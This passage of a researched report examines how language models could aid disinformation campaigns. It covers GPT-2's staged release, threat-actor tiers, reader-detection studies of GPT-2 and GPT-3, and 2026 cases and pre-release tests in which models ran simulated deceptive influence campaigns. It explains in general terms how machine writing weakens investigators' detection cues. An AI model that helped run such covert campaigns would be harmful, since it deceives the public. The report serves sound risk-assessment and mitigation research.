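# Assessing the Future Misuse Potential of Language Models for Disinformation, and When to Begin Mitigation Research

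## Influence operations and what language models add to them

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) reports that Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred of them between 2016 and early 2023. A language model is a computer program that writes text. In 2019 OpenAI used a staged release for its model GPT-2, publishing smaller versions before larger ones, with time in between to study the risks. Since then researchers have tried to estimate the misuse potential of each new model, which is how much it could help someone deliberately cause harm, given its abilities, who is likely to misuse it and what other means they have.

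A developer is badly placed to make that estimate for future models, because it can test only the models it already has. Yet some of the work on defences may have to start now. A defence, usually called a mitigation, is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse, whether in the model, in access to it, on platforms or among audiences. Every mitigation has a lead time, the time between starting research on it and having it in working use. Suppose a method of tracing machine-written text needs three years of research and negotiation with platforms, and the model that makes it necessary is two years away. A developer that waits for clear evidence of harm, which cannot come before the model does, will have the defence at least three years late. One that starts at once will have it about a year late, but may spend the three years on a danger that takes a different form or never arrives.

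Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, the summary of their 2023 study, Goldstein and colleagues favored acting early and thought it critical to set out possible steps before propagandists used language models at scale.

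### How an operation works

Concealment defines an influence operation, regardless of who sends the message or whether it is true. A ministry that publishes a speech under its own name is producing open propaganda. If it has five hundred invented citizens post the same speech, it is running an influence operation, even if every sentence is accurate. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, so the two overlap but are not the same. Some companies define disinformation differently. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) quotes Google's definition, which covers "deliberate efforts to deceive and mislead" on the open web and so describes conduct more than false statements.

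Most influence operations need personas, fake identities that pass for members of the community the operator wants to reach. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in Saint Petersburg, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists and sent private messages to people in both groups. Personas post short comments mainly to give an impression of what ordinary people think, which takes many comments. Operators also publish long articles on websites they secretly control, hoping that a reputable outlet will pick up the claims, a technique researchers call narrative laundering. They spread their content through automated accounts (bots) that repost and like it, through paid advertising, or through the platform's own recommendations. Operators sometimes want to persuade their audience or rouse people who already agree, but often they only want to draw attention away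 from an awkward story.

François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, proposed sorting influence operations under three headings: manipulative actors, deceptive behaviours and harmful content. One of the examples is a hoax of 11 September 2014, when a set of apparently unconnected Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The hoax included videos, a website and warnings to take shelter. Officials soon established that the content was false. The deceptive behaviour was coordination, which made a few operators look like many panicked residents. The actor was the Internet Research Agency, though the platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm this.

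This delay is typical because any user can see and judge content, but seeing the behaviour requires comparing many accounts, and identifying the actor requires investigators. François thought regulators had concentrated on content because it was easier to see, and warned against doing so, since one part of an operation can be genuine when another is deceptive. For example, real activists sometimes use bots, and fake accounts sometimes share true articles. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it cited fake accounts and coordination, and said it was not acting on the basis of content.

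Others have since added to the list. Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab argued in Brookings' *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework* for distribution as a fourth heading, because a platform's design determines how far a message travels. Facebook's recommendation system, for example, had helped pages by a French white supremacist group reach nearly half a million followers. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) published a version with five headings, the last two being degree and effect. The *ABCDE Framework* on Debunk.org defines degree as the audiences that an operation targeted and reached, and effect as its overall impact, a distinction that matters a great deal for judging AI.

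### What a language model is, and who controls it

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculations joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its predictions. The connection strengths are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Larger models have generally been more capable, though size is a less reliable guide to capability than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to refinement after the initial training and to extra computing power during use.

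Users give a trained model a task by writing a prompt, which is an instruction or some text to continue. With early models this took skill. In an example from Goldstein and colleagues, such a model given the prompt "What is 15 times 37?" might reply 555, or might just as plausibly add another exam question. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it briefly on a small set of further examples, which costs far less than training from scratch. One researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. A model that does badly at a task with one prompt may therefore do well with another prompt or after fine-tuning, and a tester who tries only the obvious approach will underestimate it. Finding out how much a model can do, through prompting, further training or tooling, is called elicitation.

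Developers provide access to language models in two main ways. If a company offers its model as a service, users send and receive text while the weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody monitors its use. A pre-release assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to cover whatever people may do with it later, including fine-tuning with methods that do not exist yet. Offering a model only as a service does not fully keep propagandists out. Goldstein and colleagues observed that they increasingly hire marketing firms, which have legitimate reasons to hold an account.

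### Where a model could help a propagandist

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) judges it by the change in an operation's speed, scale and depth. Uplift depends on what the actor can already do. A state agency that employs a hundred native speakers gains little from a model's fluent writing, while a lone activist writing in a foreign language may gain a lot. For this reason, threat actors, the people or groups that might misuse a model, are often classed by skill and resources.

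Language models most obviously make writing cheaper, which lets operations produce more and brings in actors who could not afford a campaign before. They may also remove some of the risk of exposure. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, ran a news site called the Inside Syria Media Center with invented journalists, whose articles began to copy from one another. An editor elsewhere noticed and started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers to write for their front sites, and the freelancers looked into their employers and exposed them. A model that writes a passable article in seconds makes both plagiarism and freelancers unnecessary.

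Language models also let influence operations vary their wording. The bot networks of 2014 to 2016 posted the same sentences repeatedly ("copypasta"), which helped investigators link the accounts. A model can word one claim in a thousand different ways. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), AI has already eroded many of the advantages that repetitive patterns gave investigators. Some probably remain, because wording was only one clue. Accounts that work together still tend to post at similar hours and promote each other, and Goldstein and colleagues expected detection to move to signals other than text.

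Investigators have also caught personas through small language errors, such as a misused idiom or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. Fluent models remove many of these errors, but Bengio and colleagues report that models still do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. An operation aimed at speakers of such a language therefore gets less help than one aimed at English speakers.

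One-to-one conversation could change operations more than any of this. The Internet Research Agency's staff wrote to people privately, but they could keep up only so many conversations, a limit chatbots don't have. Goldstein and colleagues listed real-time, personal dialogue as a new tactic, while most of the others on their list were old tactics made cheaper. They had some evidence that it might work, from an experiment in which talking to a chatbot shifted people's intentions about COVID-19 vaccination.

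That analysis dates from 2023 and is almost entirely about text written for the audience. Propagandists have since also used models to plan campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on the use of such tools to pick out audiences. A test that only compares a model's articles with human ones does not measure these uses.

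### Capability, use, reach and effect

Discussions of AI and disinformation often run together four things that need different evidence.

| | Question | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do something useful to a propagandist? | Tests, including tests before release |
| Use | Does anyone use it that way? | Developers' account records; investigations of exposed operations |
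| Reach | Does the content get to people? | Views, shares, spread between platforms and into the news |
| Effect | Does it change beliefs or behaviour? | Comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

Goldstein and colleagues described a similar chain of steps from the propagandist's side, any of which can fail. Somebody has to build a capable model, the propagandist needs access to it and a way to spread its output, and the output has to affect its target.

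Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that its real-world use for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread in early 2026. Manipulation here means influencing people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, as opposed to persuading them with reasons and evidence. The number of known cases is a minimum, because a propagandist using an open-weight model leaves no records at any AI company.

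An influence operation that uses language models won't necessarily reach many people. When OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had removed five covert operations, it added that none had "managed to engage a substantial audience". Farooq (2024), in *Content Warfare*, asked how OpenAI could be confident of that, given that the operators had posted on X, Telegram, Facebook, Medium and other sites. This is a good objection, because an AI company sees what its customers ask for but can only observe from outside what happens to the text. Social media platforms can see how the text spreads on their own sites but not the requests that produced it.

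There is at least a common yardstick for reach. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, by Ben Nimmo, then Graphika's director of investigations, sorts operations into six categories, depending on whether they stay on one platform or in one community, or spread to others, to the mainstream media and to politics. Analysts can apply the scale within hours because all of this is observable. As Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains, it leaves out any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of operators who build relationships or settle into a community and don't need a large audience. These are the operations that conversational models make cheaper. AI assistants are also becoming a channel for influence operations. Jessica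 Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that in October 2026 Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. There is no public count of how often such answers are viewed or shared.

An operation's effect is the hardest thing to establish about it. Brandt's example concerns credibility and doesn't show how many votes changed. The standard in SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) is a change in behaviour measured against a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the operation. Occasionally the counterfactual is obvious. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have taken place without it. Usually the counterfactual is less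 clear, and careful comparison tends to reduce the apparent effect. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial difference in political attitudes between those who had interacted with the agency's accounts and those who had not. They also cite research on the 2016 election in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news, so a high view count may come from a small and unusual group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also argues that mass persuasion is difficult and that social and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI-generated content does.

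These findings are mostly about persuasion, but an influence operation can work without it. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to influence what they talk about. Their piece introduces two Clemson University researchers who followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Operations may also cause distrust. In one experiment, people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to dismiss real videos as fake. Findings are also hard to compare because analysts use terms inconsistently. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* documents several names for impact, including "degree" and "effect", and two reports that both find "impact" may have measured different things.

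A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the risk is judged to change enough to call for a different response. It covers only the top row of the table, because ability is the one thing a developer can measure before release. Harm depends on all four rows. It is very roughly the number of operations that use the model, times the number of people each one reaches, times the change in each person reached, minus what the same operators would have achieved without the model. Capability affects harm by changing these quantities. If a new model doubles the posts an operation can write, but the operation was already short of readers, harm may barely change. Harm may also rise without a new model, because a platform cuts its moderation staff or someone builds an easy interface for an old open-weight model. Anyone who sets a threshold is therefore guessing, explicitly or not,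 about use, reach and effect.

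## Who would misuse a model, and why

Security analysts usually assess risk by listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely each outcome is and how much damage it would do. In the simplest version, they multiply the two estimates. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that spammers will adopt a new language model, with damage of 10 on some scale, and a 5% chance that a state agency will use it to interfere in an election, with damage of 1,000. Spam scores 9 and election interference scores 50, so election interference deserves more attention even though it is less likely. But this ranking depends on the 5%, the estimate with the least evidence behind it. If the true chance is 0.5%, election interference scores only 5 and spam ranks higher.

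OpenAI's staff reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. They quantified neither term and said far more about likelihood, which they assessed by finding out who might want such a model, what those people could already do, and whether using the model was worth the effort.

### The four releases of GPT-2

In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared from its language model: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The model had 1.5 billion parameters. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI still withheld it and released only a version with 124 million parameters (originally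 reported as 117 million). It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and announced that it would now release the model in stages. MIT Technology Review described this as a change from the company's earlier stance. The version with 774 million parameters followed in August and the full model in November, which left about three months between releases for study.

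OpenAI said that before the May release it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size of model, how much of the work a person still had to do, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It had also looked for evidence of misuse and drawn on "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest one and substantially less than the largest. This ranking was a judgement, and OpenAI acknowledged that no method existed for comparing the misuse potential of two models.

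Withholding a model only hinders people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere, so it mattered whether others could replicate GPT-2. In May 2019, OpenAI thought many actors could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A state agency that badly wanted GPT-2 that year could probably have built it, so the delay in release mainly hindered people without the skill or computing power to train a model themselves.

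OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the full model before its release. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what extremists could do with the model. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got a model that could write propaganda for each ideology.

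In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan to publish the largest model. It did not say what kind of finding would be bad enough. Middlebury's result did not stop the November release, and OpenAI reported that result in the release post. The company was reassured that readers in Cornell's survey found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and it had found no strong evidence that anybody was misusing GPT-2. Researchers had shown by experiment that misuse was possible, but OpenAI seems to have wanted signs that threat actors were attempting it.

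### What silence on the forums was worth

OpenAI's staff sorted threat actors into three tiers by skill and resources. Actors in the lowest tier have little of either and depend on tools made by others. Those in the middle tier can build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term agendas, often working for a state.

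Staff monitored the two lower tiers by reading forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misusing GPT-2 just after its first release, fewer attempts to experiment with it afterwards, and no successful deployment. In November 2019, OpenAI reported that it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or instances of misuse. Spam and phishing need a high volume of messages and can tolerate a low success rate.

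Forum discussion of misuse rose and fell with press coverage of language models, so the number of threads measures publicity as well as intent. OpenAI had presumably generated some of that publicity by announcing that it would withhold a model. Code is better evidence of intent because writing it takes time, and few people bother to do so for something they have only read about in the news. The absence of code was therefore more reassuring than the decline in discussion, which might only have reflected a drop in press coverage.

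The absence of observed misuse was reassuring only to the extent that misuse would have left a trace. Let p be the probability of misuse before anyone looks, and d the probability that monitors would notice misuse if it were happening. If monitors never raise false alarms and find nothing, the probability of misuse falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Suppose p is 20% for every tier. If amateurs boast and share tools so freely that monitors would notice them 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If monitors would notice a state agency only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 19%.

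These invented percentages illustrate a real difference between the tiers. State groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, so forums contain almost no information about them. Firms in the middle tier probably fall in between, since a company that sells fake engagement has to advertise to customers but has no reason to publish its methods.

Nine months was also a short time to watch for misuse. The platforms and the US government took years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency was behind the chemical-accident hoax of 2014. If a state agency had started using GPT-2 in the summer of 2019, outsiders might not have known by November. OpenAI acknowledged that "we cannot be aware of all threats".

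### GPT-3 and the 99% bot

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers organised their analysis of GPT-3 around harmful applications, threat actors and the external incentives that influence those actors.

The researchers counted any harmful activity that depends on producing text as a possible application, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays, abuse of legal and government procedures, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win somebody's trust. A shortage of people who can write well enough limits many of these activities, so the researchers expected misuse potential to grow as models wrote better. They were concerned that readers already had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. They did not estimate how much harm any of the applications would cause, so their assessment of risk mostly left out impact.

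For lower-tier actors, they again relied on the forums and judged that the threat was not immediate, though a significant improvement in reliability could change that. Forums were no help in assessing the top tier, so they consulted professional threat analysts. There had been no discernible change since GPT-2's release in the kinds of operations that could benefit from language models. The assessment was that the models might not be worth serious investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were significantly better than existing ways of producing text, and methods of controlling what they wrote about were still at a very early stage.

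The lack of visible change is weak evidence, and it gets weaker as models improve. Investigators can recognise machine-written text by its faults, so better models make it harder to tell which operations use them. The models of 2020 still became incoherent in long passages and contradicted themselves, which gave investigators a fair chance of noticing their use. They would have much less chance today. The argument about investment is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone having detected a model in use. A state agency with a large staff of paid writers had a method that worked, and in 2020 using a language model would have created new problems for an uncertain saving.

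Threat actors have established methods, which security analysts call tactics, techniques and procedures, and they favour those that are cheap, easy to run and easy to expand. Phishing is popular with every tier of threat actor for these reasons. Language models did not yet meet these criteria because their output is partly random. Developers can reduce this randomness, for instance by restricting the model to the most likely next words (top-k truncation), but GPT-3 still did not perform consistently without feedback from a person.

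The researchers gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes reliable posts 99% of the time and incoherent ones 1% of the time. The bot might save labour, but a person would still have to filter its output, which limits how large the operation can grow. If the bot writes 1,000 posts a day, about ten are incoherent, and someone has to read all 1,000 to find them. At ten seconds each, that takes nearly three hours. At 100,000 posts a day, it takes about 280 hours, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% does not shorten the reading, so the big saving comes when the operator feels able to stop checking the posts.

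How reliable a model must be before an actor stops checking its output depends on how much harm a bad post would do, which differs between tiers of actor. A spammer might stop checking at 99% reliability, since one garbled advertisement does not harm the business. An agency that has spent months building a persona might keep checking even at 99.9%, because a single absurd post could expose the account and lead investigators to others. An improvement in reliability that makes a model attractive to a careless actor may therefore make little difference to a careful one. This variation, which OpenAI's researchers did not discuss, makes "reliable enough" hard to define for threat actors as a whole.

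"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests that AI researchers will eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to be of greater interest to malicious actors. It proposes preparing through mitigation research, prototyping and coordination among developers. It doesn't say when this will happen or how consistent a model would have to be.

### Actors and uplift in 2026

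Misuse has since moved in the predicted direction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported removing an account it traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used the model Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The agency told Claude to use a fixed data format, keep to exact character limits and include three to four internal links per article, so that software could publish the results automatically. It also had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. These tasks require the consistency and steerability that GPT-3 lacked. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response from real people.

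LKM is hard to place in three tiers of skill and resources, because the tiers are based on the assumption that whoever has the motive also has the skill. LKM was an ordinary business that had the skill but no politics of its own, and it took different sides depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. In general, though, a government that hires such a firm can deny involvement, and a politician who could never build the system can rent it. Besides hired firms, the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report involved governments, state media, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition movement.

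Anthropic no longer treats the sophistication of a hacking operation as a reliable sign of who is behind it, since lone individuals now run campaigns that used to take a skilled team. It does not make the same claim about influence operations, and its own cases suggest that resources still matter there. In those cases, content reached the most real people when state media distributed it by radio, satellite and global television. AI has made writing easier for everyone, but a hobbyist using Claude still lacks that kind of distribution.

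Careful actors still have people review the model's output. In several of the cases, newsrooms with human editors used Claude as a kind of sub-editor. These included Russian state media outlets, where individual staff produced what would normally take a team. Some operators also used Claude for office work that was not on OpenAI's 2020 list of applications, such as employment contracts that required political loyalty and scoring systems for ranking their own staff.

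Anthropic could learn all this because it was looking at its own customers. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with GPT-2 when they ran it on their own computers, but Anthropic can sometimes see an operation on Claude while its operators are still planning it. State groups that would never post on a forum do appear in account records, though they try to hide by using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and third-party services. Anthropic first identified one Russian operation, in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside investigators. The chance of noticing a state group is clearly better than it was with forums, but nobody knows how much better. The nine cases also don't show how common each type of actor is, because Anthropic chooses examples that are notable and new.

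It is also unclear how much Claude helped these operators. Anthropic judges that it let actors with few resources work at a much larger scale than they could have managed alone. This is plausible, but nobody observed the same people attempting the same campaign without Claude.

Anthropic's tests before release have a similar gap. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out danger levels for several kinds of misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, it defines each level by how much a model could help a particular tier of actor. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level if it could give a well-resourced team what they would otherwise have to get from one of a few world-leading specialists.

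The levels for influence campaigns concern how much of the work the model takes over. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a whole deceptive operation with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. The 10% limit extends the question about the bot's human filter from single posts to the entire operation. But the definition doesn't specify who would be using the model. Cutting oversight to a tenth could greatly expand what a lone operator can do but make much less difference to a broadcaster that already employs editors.

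Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, using a version with less training in refusing harmful requests. The campaigns lasted several weeks on simulated social media, with account bans and posting limits as obstacles. One aimed to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions within a country. Over eight attempts at each campaign at the hardest setting, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. OpenAI had no method for comparing GPT-2 with another model in this way.

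However, Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that the model scores close to the maximum. Claude also simulated the users being targeted, and nobody knows whether real people would have trusted the model or changed their minds. Anthropic therefore classed the Tier 2 result as inconclusive. The scores measure capability, not uplift, because no human team ran the same campaigns without a model as a baseline. In the biological tests, by comparison, experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's).

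The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused both campaigns. None of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described involved a model of that class. The operators used Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, perhaps because those were cheaper, had been available for longer, or were good enough.

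## Testing whether machine-written propaganda passes for human work

Forum monitoring gave OpenAI some evidence about who wanted to misuse GPT-2, but none about how convincing the model's propaganda would be. One way to test that is to see whether readers can tell a model's writing from a person's. The point at which they can't looks like a natural capability threshold, because a propagandist no longer needs human writers to avoid suspicion. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 against several versions of this standard. GPT-3 roughly met it on news articles in 2020, so the test is nearly useless for comparing later models.

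### Stories about a North Korean cargo ship

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of Politiwatch, tested GPT-2 in the summer of 2019. They gave it the first one or two sentences of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. They published the research with Miles Brundage as *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). OpenAI, which had a stake in the outcome, employed Brundage and gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, as Kreps and colleagues disclose.

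*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports surveys on whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In the first survey, about 500 people for each model size read one story, either the real New York Times article or a GPT-2 version, and rated its credibility. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. One story by the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the Times article.

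These were GPT-2's best stories, roughly three out of every 20 or 25. The researchers discarded those with language mistakes, factual errors or a tendency to wander off the subject. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives two examples of the factual errors they screened for, a congressman chairing a committee that doesn't exist and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the smallest model's stories that readers saw, presumably because the alternatives were worse. Most readers still found that model's stories credible.

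Hand-picking makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose a small model writes a convincing story one time in five and a large model one time in two. Twenty attempts will produce about four convincing stories from the small model and ten from the large one. If a researcher shows readers only the best three from each, the readers will see only convincing stories and rate the models equally. But to find three convincing stories, the operator would have to read about fifteen from the small model and only six from the large one. The survey didn't measure this difference in workload.

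Prompt length also varied in the first study. The smallest model always got two sentences of the real article, while the larger models sometimes got only one. A longer opening gives the model more to work from and the reader more text from the real article, so if anything this difference helped the smallest model.

Hand-picking the stories was still a reasonable choice because Kreps and McCain wanted to know what an operator with good English and some spare time could achieve. A newsroom with human editors selects stories this way, but to imitate a spammer, the researchers needed stories that nobody had read first.

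### The unedited version

In October 2019 Kreps and McCain reported a second study, in which no one hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same New York Times article, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 respondents read one story each. The respondents again came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

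Respondents rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total into a credibility index from 1 to 10. The mean index was 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion model. This corresponds to an average rating on the original four-point scale of about 2.7 for the smallest model and just under 3 for the largest.

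The first step up in size raised the index by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19, and only the first difference was statistically significant. This result reassured OpenAI before the full release, but Kreps and McCain themselves expected the second difference to become significant with more respondents. They also noted that 19 of 200 people gave the largest model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the middle one, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. The study supports the claim that doubling the model's size did not greatly increase its credibility on this task, but not the stronger conclusion in their write-up that the largest model had no significantly higher capability for misuse, because misuse involves much more than one kind of news story.

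The choice of story probably helped GPT-2 as well, because North Korean diplomacy in 2019 was strange enough that readers would accept a lot. "All bets are off with Trump as president," one respondent wrote to explain a rating. Many noticed contradictions or missing sources and still judged the story credible because it seemed plausible. Solaiman and colleagues found that ratings of accuracy varied more between model sizes than ratings of believability did, but that believability mattered more to readers' overall impression. This explains why a better model gained so little, since it improved most in accuracy. Readers' tolerance had limits, and one who read the smallest model's output objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars.

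All the respondents in the second study read GPT-2 stories, so the index compares the three models but doesn't show how close any of them came to a real newspaper. The survey also had no question about who wrote the story. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the author might be a machine. These conditions are fairly close to how people encounter propaganda, since no one warns them to look out for it. However, few people in 2019 knew that a program could write a news article, and readers today may be more suspicious.

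### GPT-3 and the 52% result

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 by asking readers directly whether a human or a machine had written each news article. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words to go with them. A program selected the articles to prevent cherry-picking. For each model, around 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and marked each as very likely human, more likely human, very likely machine, more likely machine, or "I don't know". Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses.

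The researchers also included deliberately bad articles as a control, to check that participants were paying attention. They generated these articles using a small model with no example articles to imitate and extra randomness in its choice of words.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of human judges | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
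| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If half the articles come from each source, accuracy is 1/2 + (m − h)/2, where m is the share of machine-written articles that judges call machine-written and h is the share of human-written articles that they wrongly call machine-written. At 86% accuracy, m was 72 percentage points higher than h. At 52%, the gap was only 4 points.

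A gap of 4 points is too small to help someone reading the news. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written, and a reader suspects 52% of machine-written articles and 48% of human ones. An article the reader suspects then has about a 1.1% chance of being machine-written, barely above the 1% chance for an article picked at random. Even with the 86% accuracy people achieved on the bad control, the chance would be only about 6%, because human articles are much more common.

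Longer articles might have been easier to identify as machine-written, since GPT-3 tended to lose coherence. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 12 world news stories from Reuters and versions written by GPT-3 that averaged about 500 words. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the control.

The averages combine articles with very different results. Only 12% of judgements were correct for GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Even the easiest to spot, a rambling piece about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, was judged correctly only 61% of the time. An operator who could choose among articles would publish the more convincing ones.

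The score also depends on who the judges are. Brown and colleagues deliberately recruited from the general American public. In a separate study by Ippolito and others, described by Solaiman and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance, while university students did much better after reviewing some examples as a group. GPT-3 also had no information about what had happened in the events it described, so it made up the details. A judge with a search engine and ten minutes might have caught many of its articles. The 52% therefore applies to untrained people who can't check what they read, and most of a propagandist's audience fits that description.

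Brown and colleagues called GPT-3's ability to write such articles "a concerning milestone", though they saw no immediate threat from less skilled actors. These views are compatible because readers' average accuracy at spotting the machine-written articles, 52%, is a poor measure of how reliably GPT-3 wrote convincing ones. A careful operator would still have had to check its output. Even so, GPT-3 came close to human writing without an editor, a large advance on GPT-2, which had needed one to match the New York Times for credibility.

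### Six propaganda tasks

Propagandists do more than imitate news articles. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested GPT-3 more broadly, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | How it did |
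|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short posts on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a story with a given outlook | Well, and consistently after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent material for a new conspiracy theory | Imitated the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
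| Wedging | Write messages that provoke or divide particular groups | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Change people's views on a political question | Changed survey answers, with humans choosing the messages |

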